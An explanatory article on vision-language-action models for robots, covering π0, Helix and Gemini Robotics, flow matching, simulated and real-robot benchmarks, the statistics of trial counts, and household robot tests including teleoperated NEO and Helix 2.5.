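Most current VLAs combine a large network, which interprets scenes well but runs slowly, with a small one that contains much less knowledge of the world but can keep up with a moving arm. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes one such VLA from the American company Physical Intelligence. A vision-language model with 3 billion parameters processes the camera images and the instruction. A network with 300 million parameters, called the action expert, uses the result to produce 50 movements at once.

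At 50 movements a second, a chunk of 50 movements lasts one second. The newer π0.7 replaces each chunk after 15 or 25 movements (0.3 or 0.5 seconds) so that the robot can respond to new images. The robot starts the next chunk without pausing, because training prepares the network for delays of up to 240 milliseconds. But if a cup tips over just after the cameras take an image, the arm may continue for half a second as if the cup were still upright.

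Figure's *Helix* describes a sharper division between two networks in the first version of the company's VLA. A network with 7 billion parameters interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second. It passes a list of numbers, not words, to a network with 80 million parameters, which outputs movements 200 times a second, or about 25 for each interpretation. The small network also receives the newest camera images directly, so it can adjust a grip without waiting for the large one. In training, Figure gave the two networks images from slightly different moments, to match the delay between them on the real robot.

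The first Helix controlled only the upper body. Helix 02 also controls the legs and adds a third layer, System 0, the balance controller that learned from human movement. The middle network now receives signals from touch sensors in the fingertips, which Figure reports can detect a force of three grams.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, announced in March 2025, runs a large neural network in a data centre and a small one on the robot. About a quarter of a second passes between an image and the resulting movement, but the model produces several movements at a time, so the robot can still make 50 a second. Google DeepMind reported that the model more than doubled the performance of other leading vision-language-action models on its tests of unfamiliar conditions, though that ratio alone doesn't show how often the robot succeeded.

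Gemini Robotics 1.5 followed in September 2025, together with a separate planning model. The planner breaks a request into steps and passes each one on in words, much as SayCan did. But a VLA carries out the steps, so the planner isn't limited to a fixed list of skills.

### How random numbers become a movement

π0's action expert uses a method called flow matching, which starts with random numbers and gradually turns them into a chunk of movements. For a robot with two arms, each with six joints and a gripper, a 50-step chunk contains 700 numbers.

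Let A be a chunk that an operator recorded, ε a list of random numbers of the same length, and τ a number between 0 and 1. Training mixes the two:

A(τ) = τA + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded movement. In between, it changes at a constant rate of A − ε. The network v receives the mixture and the observation o, which consists of the images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles. Training adjusts the network to predict the rate of change, by making the average of this error as small as possible:

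L = ‖v(A(τ), o) − (A − ε)‖²

Black and colleagues print the target as ε − A, but A − ε is the version that fits their rule for producing movements. That rule starts from fresh random numbers and takes ten steps of size δ = 0.1:

A(τ + δ) = A(τ) + δ v(A(τ), o)

After the tenth step, τ is 1 and the robot has a chunk that it can carry out.

The method is useful when there is more than one good way to move. Suppose a cup stands between the gripper and a sponge. In half of the demonstrations the operator passed 4 cm to the left of the cup's centre, and in the other half 4 cm to the right. A network that learns by ordinary regression, which minimises the squared difference from the recorded movements, will output the average, 0 cm, and the gripper will hit the cup.

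With flow matching, the random starting number determines which way the gripper goes. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm and the starting number is 0.5 cm to the right, a perfectly trained network moves it to 4 cm to the right in ten steps, while a start 0.5 cm to the left ends 4 cm to the left. The gripper clears the cup in both cases.

RT-2's tokens can also avoid averaging, because the network assigns a separate probability to each bin. But RT-2 generates tokens one at a time, so a chunk of 700 numbers would take 700 tokens. Flow matching produces all 700 numbers together in ten steps. Ordinary regression can work too, and Figure used it to train the first Helix.

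### π0.7 and the limits of a single instruction

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with about 5 billion parameters that Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. Besides the request, the model's input can include the current step, such as "open the fridge door", and pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. A separate image generator makes the pictures, which help because words often leave out important details, such as where to grip the door handle.

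The input also describes how well the robot should do the job. People scored the training recordings from 1 to 5 for quality and marked the mistakes. In use, the robot always receives a request for quality 5 with no mistakes. These labels let the company train on failed attempts without teaching the robot to repeat them. In a test on folding laundry, a model trained without the labels could get worse as the researchers added lower-quality recordings, while a model trained with them kept improving. Failed attempts are plentiful and easy to collect, so this could ease the shortage of robot data.

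π0.7 often succeeds in more than 90% of attempts at tasks from its training, and in 60% to 80% of attempts at new tasks or at familiar tasks on a different robot. The best-documented new case is folding shirts with a pair of industrial arms. Physical Intelligence had recorded laundry folding only on other, mostly smaller and lighter robots. π0.7 succeeded in 80% of attempts with the industrial arms. Ten experienced teleoperators, who had also never folded shirts with these arms, succeeded in 80.6%. The comparison is with people's first attempts, and they would probably improve with practice.

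In the shirt test, π0.7 came closer to producing a new movement than RT-2 did. Operators of the smaller robot often approached the cloth with a tilted gripper, whereas π0.7 moved the larger industrial arms' grippers straight down, which suited those arms better. But its training data included other tasks on the industrial arms, so the model may have combined a grip learned on them with a task learned on the smaller robot.

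Robots still need more than one instruction for longer tasks that are new to them. Physical Intelligence's own summary, *π0.7* (2026), describes a robot that is asked to "load a sweet potato into the air fryer". It makes a few false starts and completes only part of the job. It does much better when a person talks it through the steps, with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato". The person never touches the controls but still plans the steps and watches for the right moment to give the next instruction, so a coached run isn't autonomous.

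After several coaching sessions, however, the company trained a planning model on the person's instructions, and the robot then did the new tasks about as well without the coach. Nobody had to teleoperate it through them. If this works widely, teaching a robot a new task could become much cheaper, at least when the task uses only movements the robot can already make.

It is hard to tell how new the air-fryer task was to the model. Physical Intelligence searched its recordings and found two in which a robot closed an air fryer, and some related data from a public collection. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that with so much varied data, even the model's makers can't always know which tasks it has seen. Claims of zero-shot success therefore become harder to check as the training data grows.

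Physical Intelligence's latest release lets customers adapt its models to their own robots. According to *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026), a customer uploads recordings, trains a version of the model and runs it over the internet. One customer, Almond, spent four days on this process before filming its robot smoothing the rough edges of metal or plastic spacers. Others use the models for jobs such as loading a dump truck. The announcement gives no success rates and notes that some customers had trouble with their network connections.

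Customers collect demonstrations, train the model, test it, and use the failures to decide what to record next. This is good evidence that the models shorten the setup for a new job, but also that an instruction in words is rarely enough. In an earlier project, Physical Intelligence worked with the robot company Weave on folding laundry. Including Weave's own recordings in the model's early training halved the number of interventions per load, which shows how much the result still depended on data from that job.

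### Helix 02 and the dishwasher

In Figure's best-known video demonstration of Helix 02, a Figure 03 robot unloads a dishwasher, walks across a full-sized kitchen, stacks the dishes in cabinets, then reloads the dishwasher and starts it. When its hands are full, it closes a drawer with its hip and lifts the dishwasher door with its foot. The sequence lasts four minutes and contains 61 actions.

Figure reports that the robot worked from its own sensors, without teleoperation, resets or human intervention. If so, the demonstration is a clear advance on videos of robots that stop walking before they use their hands. The robot had to keep its balance while carrying things and keep track of what it had already done. Figure also mentions "implicit error recovery", which presumably means the robot can correct small mistakes without a separate recovery routine.

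The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that Figure gave no error rate or number of attempts, that the dishes were plastic, and that it is unclear how well the robot would work in a different kitchen. Figure also did not say in its announcement how much the robot had practised in the kitchen shown, or whether a person gave it one instruction for the whole job or a series of shorter ones.

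If each of the 61 actions succeeds 99% of the time and the robot can't recover from a failure, it has a 54% chance of completing all 61, so the number of runs attempted matters.

| Success per action | Chance of a clean run | Average number of takes for one clean run |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4% | 23 |
| 99% | 54% | 1.8 |
| 99.9% | 94% | 1.1 |

Even if the robot failed at one action in 20, the crew could have made the film in about an hour and a half of takes, or less if they stopped each take at the first failure.

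A robot that can correct its errors is more likely to finish the task. If it fails at 5% of actions at first but notices and corrects four of every five failures, its effective success rate is 99% per action, and its chance of finishing rises from 4% to 54%. Some errors can't be corrected, such as breaking a glass. A robot can pick up a dropped plastic cup and try again, so plastic dishes may have made the task easier as well as safer.

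The film is also not good evidence that the robot follows instructions. A policy that had learned only this routine in this kitchen could produce the same four minutes whatever it was asked to do. A simple test would be to leave the kitchen as it is and ask the robot to unload only the cups. The later Helix 2.5 provides more useful evidence about other surroundings. Salvador reports that it completed just over half of its household trials in unfamiliar homes.

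### Whether the robot uses the words

A policy may not use the instruction it receives. Suppose that in every training recording with a carrot and a plate on the table, the operator puts the carrot on the plate. A policy can then reproduce every recording perfectly from the images alone, without using the instruction, and it will also do well in any test that pairs the same scene with the same request. Testers have to keep the scene the same and change the request to find out whether the words affect what the robot does.

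LIBERO-Plus, the stress test in which a new camera position sharply reduced one VLA's success rate, also varied the wording of the instructions. The models' scores barely changed, but further tests indicated that the models tended to ignore the instructions altogether rather than understand different wordings of the same request.

LIBERO-Pro, another modified version of the LIBERO benchmark, swaps the positions of objects in some tests and changes the task itself in others. *World Action Agent* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collects results from both kinds of test for two VLAs on three groups of LIBERO-Pro's simulated tasks.

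| Model | Objects swapped | Task changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0% in all three groups | 0% in all three groups |
| π0.5 | 17% to 38% | 0% to 1% |

OpenVLA's results reveal little about language, because it failed just as completely when only the objects' positions changed. π0.5's results are more informative, because it could still do some tasks after objects had moved but almost none after the request had changed. However, the new tasks also involved unfamiliar combinations of objects, so π0.5 may have understood the requests but been unable to carry them out.

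Physical Intelligence, which makes π0.5, acknowledges the problem. Ai and colleagues write that if a robot always does the same thing in a given scene, a model trained on those recordings will often ignore language there. They tested π0.7 by reversing a table-clearing task. Robots in the training recordings had always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, so the test instruction was to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub. π0.7 did this far better than the company's earlier models.

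This is strong evidence that π0.7 uses the words, because a policy that acted on the scene alone would have sorted everything the usual way. The result was more mixed on a second reversed task, in which the recordings showed robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave and the instruction was to do the reverse. π0.7 succeeded only with generated pictures of the next step, so the instruction worked mainly through the image generator, which was trained on far more varied data than the robot policy.

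The company also tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, using 14 sequences of three to six instructions each. The company reports a high success rate but counts each instruction separately, so the robot probably completed a smaller share of the full sequences.

Figure had a vision-language model watch clips of the teleoperated recordings and write the instruction that would have led to each one. This produces varied wording with little human effort, but it doesn't solve the problem of the carrot and the plate, because a clip in which the operator does the usual thing will get the usual instruction. Figure also reports that the first Helix picked up thousands of unfamiliar items from clutter on request, and chose a toy cactus when asked for "the desert item". Choosing one item from a cluttered table requires the robot to use the words, so this would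 be good evidence if Figure had published how often the robot chose correctly.

Zhang and colleagues try another solution, similar to SayCan. A general vision-language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, controls the robot through software tools without training on robot movements. It proposes a gripper position, receives a preview of the result, and can revise the position before the robot moves. With a library of written and illustrated skills drawn from demonstrations, the system succeeded in 48% to 93% of attempts at the changed tasks, where π0.5 had scored at most 1%.

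The changed tasks were therefore physically possible for the simulated robot, and a model that keeps its general knowledge of language can work out what they require. But the system averaged 150 seconds and 31 model calls per attempt. Its best results also relied on exact three-dimensional data from the simulator, although it did only slightly worse with simulated depth-camera images. For now, it follows unfamiliar instructions better than π0.5, but it is much too slow for jobs in which objects slip, roll or arrive on a conveyor.

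## Laboratory tests of learned robot control

Companies rarely publish how many attempts it took to film a robot following instructions. Laboratories do count attempts, and they run most of them in simulation, where a failed run has almost no consequences. Simulated scores can be very high, so it matters whether they stay high when the scene changes, when something goes wrong, or when a real robot does the task.

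### Near-perfect scores on LIBERO

LIBERO, the most widely used of these simulated benchmarks, appeared in 2023 to test whether a robot could carry knowledge from one task to the next. It has 130 tasks, in which a simulated arm might put a bowl on a plate or open a drawer. Tasks in LIBERO-Spatial differ in how the objects are arranged, those in LIBERO-Object differ in which item the robot handles, and those in LIBERO-Goal differ in what the robot is asked to do. LIBERO-100 combines these differences across 90 shorter tasks and 10 longer ones. At the end of each run, a program checks whether every object is where the instruction requires.

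*LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 94.5% to 98.4% on the four groups for OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA. Another model, SimpleVLA-RL, has reached 99.1%.

Policies get such scores mainly because the test closely resembles their training. Developers train them on demonstrations of the same tasks, and each test run starts from a familiar scene with the objects moved slightly. A policy can therefore do well by repeating a practised movement with small corrections. Some developers no longer report LIBERO results, because the benchmark can't distinguish good policies from better ones.

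Two earlier tests modified the LIBERO benchmark. Scores fell sharply when LIBERO-Plus moved the camera and when LIBERO-Pro swapped the objects' positions. Both tests change an existing scene, so a low score doesn't always show which ability is missing.

### New objects, positions and wording

In *VLA-GAUGE*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) built 270 new simulated scenes to separate these abilities. The scenes fall into six groups of 45, and each group varies mainly one thing, such as the look of an object or the wording of the request. Some scenes stay within the range of LIBERO's training tasks, and others go beyond it. Twelve models each attempted every scene 50 times, for a total of 13,500 runs per model.

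| What the scenes vary | Average within LIBERO's range | Average beyond it | π0.5 beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and texture of objects, look-alikes | 45.0% | 8.3% | 49.1% |
| Wording of the request | 33.2% | 7.2% | 42.7% |
| Everyday knowledge needed | 40.5% | 7.9% | 46.4% |
| Positions and distances | 16.0% | 8.4% | 47.1% |
| Type of movement | 34.7% | 8.4% | 65.6% |
| Several skills in sequence | 28.1% | 2.8% | 22.0% |

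SimpleVLA-RL, which scored 99.1% on LIBERO, succeeded in 8.0% of runs overall. The best model, π0.5, reached 57.0% and raised the averages considerably. The other 11 models averaged about 4% beyond LIBERO's range.

The low scores within LIBERO's range are more surprising, since these scenes use familiar kinds of layout and request. The time limit may be one cause. Xiao and colleagues stopped each run after 1.1 times the average number of steps people needed, so a policy that hesitated or needed a second try could fail while still making progress. A looser limit would probably raise the scores, but it seems unlikely to close a gap of 90 points.

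Xiao and colleagues also disturbed the scenes without changing the task. They altered what the camera sees (including lighting and image noise), where things are, and how accurately the arm carries out commands. All three types of disturbance can easily occur in a real kitchen in one evening. On a scale where 100 means a model does as well as it did undisturbed, the models averaged 16.5 with one type of disturbance and 2.9 with all three at once.

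π0.5 could learn tasks it had always failed once it was trained on demonstrations from similar scenes. Xiao and colleagues took 27 scenes in which every model had failed every time, trained π0.5 further on 21 of them, and tested it on the other six. Its success rate rose by 72.4 percentage points, but six scenes are too few to show how far the improvement extends.

A policy called VLAct reached 82.6% on LIBERO-Plus in August 2026, according to *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), so developers have made progress on the disturbances that used to make their models fail. Results on another benchmark suggest that this progress may not extend very far. On the simulated tasks of *RoboDojo*, the same method succeeded in 7.6% of attempts, which still ranked sixth among 35 policies.

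### Recovering from a failed grasp

LIBERO-Recover starts each run from a scene that a robot has already disrupted, rather than the tidy scene of an ordinary LIBERO run. Liu and colleagues ran six models on LIBERO's tasks, used a vision-language model to find when each failed run went wrong, and restored the simulator to that moment. This produced 2,178 scenes at four levels of difficulty. The table gives the recovery rate of the best model at each level. These rates varied across LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

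| Level | What the robot has to do | Best model's recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeat the action, because nothing has moved | 39% to 57% |
| 2 | Adjust the action to an object that has shifted | 13% to 42% |
| 3 | Put the object right first, such as a displaced bowl | 9% to 35% |
| 4 | Clear away something else that now blocks the task | 0% to 12% |

OpenVLA-OFT almost never failed on LIBERO itself but recovered in 16% to 33% of the scenes. Part of the gap comes from how Liu and colleagues collected the scenes. They probably left out slips that a model corrected at once, so the scenes overrepresent slips that these models handle badly. The published results also need some caution, because π0 and OpenVLA-OFT have the same non-zero recovery rate, to one decimal place, in six of 16 categories. This is unlikely to be chance and may be a copying error.

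Policies recovered better when they planned four movements at a time instead of 32, since they observed the scene again sooner. Training on recoveries helped less. Four people teleoperated the simulated arm through 3,184 recoveries, and adding these recordings to OpenVLA-OFT's training data improved its performance by one to four percentage points.

Recovery is also weak on real hardware. Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, used a cheap open-source tabletop arm whose joints have some play and don't return to exactly the same place. They trained four policies on 100 demonstrations of each of four tasks and ran each policy 20 times per task, for a total of 320 runs. A run counted as a success only if the objects ended up in the right places without human help.

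| Task | ACT | SmolVLA | Wall-X | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a pen from left to right | 75% | 70% | 95% | 95% |
| Put the pink block on a plate, remove the others | 0% | 5% | 0% | 10% |
| Pack all the snacks into a box | 10% | 10% | 30% | 55% |
| Put a pen into a pen holder | 50% | 45% | 80% | 65% |
| Average | 34% | 33% | 51% | 56% |

π0.5 recovered from eight of the 26 failures that gave it a chance to do so, or 31%. ACT, a simpler policy that takes no instruction in words, recovered from two of 31. A common fault was to carry on as if an earlier step had worked, for example by moving an empty gripper to the box.

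These rates are far too low for a long household task. If a robot failed at 5% of the 61 actions in the dishwasher routine and corrected 31% of those failures, as π0.5 did here, it would have about a 12% chance of finishing.

### How many trials a claim needs

π0.5 beat Wall-X in the SO-101 test by 45 successes to 41, out of 80 runs each. Repeating the test could easily reverse the order. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and n is the number of runs per policy, the 95% margin of error on the difference is roughly

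1.96 √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

which here is about 15 percentage points, three times the gap. To measure a gap of that kind to within 5 points, Yu and Qiu would have needed about 770 runs of each policy.

For a single success rate, a common choice is the Wilson interval. If p̂ is the observed rate, its limits are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Over many repeated tests, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time. Nine successes in ten trials give an interval of about 60% to 98%, so the robot may fail almost every second time or hardly ever.

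| Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 180 of 200 | 85% to 93% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

A perfect record leaves room for failure too. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives approximately

f = 3/n

A robot that completes 30 trials without a failure could still fail up to about 10% of the time. Showing that it succeeds at least 99.9% of the time takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 in total if one fails. At three minutes per trial, including the time to reset the scene, 3,000 trials take 150 hours.

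A robot that succeeds 99.9% of the time has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. To pass such a test reliably, its true success rate must be well above 99.9%. This calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and represent the conditions of use, so 3,000 successes with one mug on one table show very little about how the robot would handle other mugs.

Few robotics papers report nearly this many runs. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues calculate that 50 runs usually leave an uncertainty interval 20 to 30 percentage points wide, and they warn that many papers may be measuring statistical noise.

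### Toyota's blind comparison

That warning comes from a team at Toyota Research Institute, which ran one of the most careful real-robot comparisons so far. The team tested whether a policy learns a new task better after training on many others, a step called pretraining. It pretrained its "large behaviour models" on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including more than 500 tasks recorded in-house. It then trained them further on single tasks (fine-tuning) and compared them with policies trained on one task from the start. The comparison took 1,800 runs on pairs of real arms and more than 47,000 in simulation.

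The people who ran the real robots did not know which policy they were testing. This matters because they had to make many small judgements when they placed the objects, decided when a robot was stuck and stopped the run. Someone who hopes the new policy will win may give it ten seconds longer, or count a slightly crooked mug as a success.

The team fixed the starting scenes in advance, and operators arranged each one to match a stored image, as in *RoboDojo*. They ran all the policies on one scene, in random order, before moving on to the next, so changes in lighting or a loosening gripper did not systematically disadvantage any policy.

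*FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of test scenes can affect a model's success rate. In a simulated pick-up task, software learned from earlier failures which objects and positions were likely to cause trouble. When this software chose the scenes, the success rate of the same model, GR00T N1.6, fell from 64.4% to 34.7%. A tester who picks the positions on the day could unintentionally shift a result just as far in either direction.

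Pretraining helped most where task-specific data was scarce. When the robot had to put a kiwi in the centre of the table, a task with only 49 demonstrations, the single-task policy succeeded in 44% of 50 real runs and the pretrained, fine-tuned policy in 82%. For turning a mug the right way up, which had 490 demonstrations, the rates were 84% and 88%, a difference of two runs.

Barreiros and colleagues (2025) also tried long tasks unlike those in the pretraining data, such as coring and slicing an apple or fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle wheel. The single-task policy never finished setting a breakfast tray. A pretrained policy given 15% of the demonstrations completed more of the steps than the single-task policy did with all of them. Overall, pretraining cut the data needed for a new task by a factor of three to five, and the fine-tuned policies performed better with unfamiliar objects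 and lighting.

Without fine-tuning, the pretrained model lost its advantage. It succeeded in 20% of the kiwi runs and 56% of the mug runs, less often than the single-task policies did, and sometimes did a different task from the one requested. The team suspects that the model's small language component was the cause. The study therefore provides good evidence that broad training makes a new task easier to teach, but little evidence that a robot can do the task without being taught it.

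The differences between the policies' success rates are more informative than the rates themselves. The team made the tasks hard, aiming for success about half the time, because two policies that both score 99% are difficult to tell apart.

### RoboArena's pairwise tests

Toyota's robots all worked at similar tables, in tests that one organisation designed. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) set no fixed tasks and spread the testing over seven universities. A central server gives an evaluator two policies without naming them. The evaluator chooses any scene and instruction, runs both policies from the same starting position, scores each one's progress from 0 to 100, and records which was better and why.

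To turn such comparisons into a ranking, a standard method gives each policy a strength θ and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

so a policy whose strength is 1 higher should win about 73% of the time. The method then finds the strengths that best fit the results. It treats every comparison alike, though, and an instruction that defeats both policies reveals little about either. Atreya and colleagues therefore added terms for the difficulty of the task and for policies that are better at some tasks than others.

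One study ranked seven policies using 612 pairwise comparisons. To check the ranking, it also ran the other five policies in each scene, for a total of 4,284 runs. The pairwise ranking agreed well with this full test after only about 100 comparisons. A conventional test of 17 fixed tasks, with 44 runs per policy, agreed much less well, even though it used real robots. Evidently, a policy can perform well on 17 tasks in a few places and still be mediocre elsewhere.

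The strongest policy was π0-FAST-DROID, a relative of π0 that outputs its movements as tokens. It had been pretrained on many robot tasks, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that pretraining. Policies that output tokens generally ranked above flow-matching policies, including one built on π0, so the output format seems to have mattered as well.

A ranking also can't show that any policy is good enough to use, because the winner of every comparison might still fail at most tasks. Evaluators often gave two policies the same progress score and preferred the one that moved faster or more confidently. Those preferences are useful information, but they don't measure how often a policy succeeds. *RoboColosseum* (2026) also points out that RoboArena uses a single type of robot arm, and that it's hard to change one condition at a time because evaluators choose their own scenes.

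### Household tasks in BEHAVIOR

Most tasks in these tests take a robot a few minutes at most. The 2026 BEHAVIOR challenge set 100 longer household jobs, such as cooking a brisket or tidying a bathroom, for a simulated robot that has to move around a home. Nobody has run the whole set on a real robot. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), which describes the second-placed entry, reports ten public versions of each task and a time limit of 1.5 times the average time people needed.

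The challenge publishes a success rate, which counts only finished jobs, and a Q-score, which measures the share of goal conditions the robot has met, according to *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026). A robot that puts away seven of ten objects has a Q-score of 0.7.

A system called A²-MEAS achieved one of the strongest results. It finished 41.4% of 500 runs on the first 50 tasks, with a Q-score of 0.62, according to *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026). Its results varied widely by task. It cooked the brisket in seven of ten runs but never cleaned the patio. In the bathroom, it met 70% of the conditions on average but finished the job in only two of ten runs.

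These results are from the public versions, which teams can use while they improve their systems. The official ranking uses private versions. The challenge also gives little evidence about pretraining, because the entries differ in many other ways. The second-placed team writes that limited time and computing power left little room for controlled comparisons.

### When simulation predicts real results

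The best test of a simulator is to run the same task in simulation and on a real robot. The Toyota team did this for the kiwi and mug tasks, with about 200 simulated runs and 50 real ones per policy. Simulated runs ended at a fixed time, while operators let a real robot continue as long as it was making progress. The last column shows what the real results would have been under the simulation's time limit.

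| Task and policy | Simulation | Real robot | Real robot, same time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiwi, single-task | 13.5% | 44% | 20% |
| Kiwi, pretrained only | 2% | 20% | 4% |
| Kiwi, fine-tuned | 9% | 82% | 70% |
| Mug, single-task | 37.5% | 84% | 46% |
| Mug, pretrained only | 48.5% | 56% | 28% |
| Mug, fine-tuned | 46.5% | 88% | 50% |

The time limit explains most of the gap between simulated and real results for the mug, but not for the kiwi. Under the same limit, the fine-tuned policy succeeded in 9% of simulated kiwi runs and 70% of real ones. Simulation also ranked the policies incorrectly. It placed the single-task policy first for the kiwi and the model without fine-tuning first for the mug, although that model came last on the real robot.

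In many simulated kiwi runs, the fine-tuned policy never moved. The policies seem to have learned to wait, because the simulated demonstrations had more idle time before the operator moved the arm than the real ones did. The real robots started promptly, so the simulator's physics may not be the main cause of the failures in simulation.

Simulation predicted real results much better when averaged over many tasks. Fine-tuned models beat single-task policies in both simulated and real runs, on familiar and new tasks. Real runs on the breakfast tray task also supported the simulated result for how much data fine-tuning saves. Thousands of simulated runs can therefore help developers compare two training methods, provided the runs cover many tasks, but customers still need real tests to measure how often a robot will fail at a specific task, such as dropping a kiwi.

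## Robots in homes

The household jobs in the BEHAVIOR challenge took place in simulation. Real homes have no fixtures, mapped routes or barriers set up for robots, and their furniture and belongings vary, so they are a good test of how well a robot works in unfamiliar places. 1X already sells a humanoid for household chores, and Physical Intelligence and Figure have tested their policies in homes that were not in the training data.

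### NEO and its remote operators

1X's NEO is a two-legged humanoid robot that costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. It is about 1.65 m tall and weighs just under 30 kg, according to Notebookcheck's *1X NEO*. Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, describes it as soft-bodied and slow-moving, with a four-hour battery life.

The low weight matters because NEO has to work without the plexiglass walls that surround Digit. If its centre of mass is 0.85 m above the floor, a fall releases about 250 joules, which is roughly a fifth as much as a fall by Digit v5 but could still hurt a small child.

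1X advertises NEO as autonomous by default. If the robot can't yet do a chore on its own, the owner can book a session with a 1X operator, who wears a virtual-reality headset, sees through the robot's cameras and controls its movements. 1X uses recordings of these sessions as training data, so the robot may later do the chore alone.

Early NEO customers have to allow remote guidance and data recording in their homes, according to Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO, a $20,000 Home Humanoid*. But they can schedule the sessions, approve each takeover, declare parts of the home off limits and have software blur some of what the operator sees.

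In the best-known independent test, The Wall Street Journal tried NEO in October 2025. Human operators did most of the chores, and the robot still struggled with basic tasks, according to a summary by Particle.news. Putting three items into a dishwasher took about five minutes.

In early 2026, 1X announced a "world model" that generates a short video of its robot NEO doing the requested chore, then works out the movements that would produce that video. 1X claimed that NEO could now act "across countless scenarios", but this claim doesn't include a number of attempts or a success rate. By July, NEO also had new hands with touch sensors. Yet in October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, still described a robot controlled by a person in a headset.

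It is unclear how many NEOs are in private homes. 1X planned to ship the first orders in 2026, and Notebookcheck expected the first American customers to receive theirs by the end of the year. In October, TIME named NEO one of the year's best inventions (*1X Neo*, 2026), but the listing doesn't measure how often the robot needs help.

The subscription price gives 1X a strong reason to reduce teleoperation. If an operator costs $20 an hour, $499 a month pays for about 25 hours, even if the robot itself cost nothing, so an hour of teleoperated housework a day would cost more than the subscription. If NEO worked alone 90% of the time, one operator could in principle serve ten homes, but fewer in practice, because many households want the dishes done at the same time, straight after dinner.

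### What a teleoperated success shows

When an operator uses NEO to load a dishwasher, success shows that the robot's joints, motors, hands and cameras are good enough for the job. It is not evidence that a policy could do the job without the operator. The same is true of the film of Stanford's PR1 doing household chores.

A failure by an operator is harder to interpret, because a local policy controlling the same body might do better. Most operators feel little or nothing through the controls, and they see the video late. If the delay is 0.2 seconds and the robot's hand moves at 0.3 m/s, the hand is already 6 cm beyond where the operator sees it. Operators therefore tend to move slowly.

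Testing a human operator and a policy on the same robot and the same scenes can help separate the limits of the robot's body from those of its policy. Suppose each attempts 100 scenes, and the operator succeeds in 95 and the policy in 60. In at least 35 of the policy's 40 failures, the body was capable of the job, so a better policy could have succeeded. In Physical Intelligence's shirt-folding test, by contrast, π0.7 and the operators both succeeded about 80% of the time, so the test gave no sign that the policy was limiting the robot's performance.

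At a Tesla event near Los Angeles in October 2024, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests. Bloomberg later reported that people had remotely controlled many of these interactions. The event was reasonable evidence that Optimus's arms could hand a guest a cup, but not that Tesla's software could make them do so without a human operator.

### π0.5 in unfamiliar homes

Physical Intelligence introduced π0.5, a model that controls robots, in April 2025 with a test in three real homes that were not in its training data. The robots had two arms on a wheeled base. When π0.5 receives a request such as "clean the kitchen", it first writes the next step in words, for example "pick up the plate", and then outputs the movements for that step.

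The company had recorded about 400 hours of such robots at work in about 100 homes. These recordings made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from other kinds of robots, laboratory tasks and the web.

In the three test homes, the robots put dishes in a sink, laundry in a basket and loose items in a drawer. They completed most of the steps, and each task took a few minutes. The company gave partial credit for unfinished tasks, much as BEHAVIOR's Q-score does, so a robot that always left one of five dishes on the counter would average 80% without ever finishing the task.

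Physical Intelligence tested how much additional homes help by training versions of π0.5 on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 places and comparing them in mock kitchens and bedrooms. Scores generally rose with the number of places. The version trained on data from 104 places did about as well as one also trained on data from the test rooms, so the remaining failures on these simple tasks had little to do with the rooms being unfamiliar.

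π0.5 did much worse without the other training data, even when it had practised in the test rooms. A company that wants a robot to work in any kitchen therefore doesn't have to record in every kitchen, but a few hundred hours of recorded housework weren't enough on their own.

### Helix 2.5 in 30 rented homes

Figure published a larger and stricter test on 17 September 2026. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, as Adcock (2026) announced, and had Figure 03 humanoids do three chores in them. A policy called Helix 2.5 controlled the whole body, including the legs. 박정환 (2026) reports the conditions and counts in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*.

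| Chore | Criterion for success | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Making a bed | Both pillows and both top corners of the duvet in place, duvet spread out | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
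| Total | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's own text gives 9% for the total without pretraining, although 35 of 420 is 8.3%.

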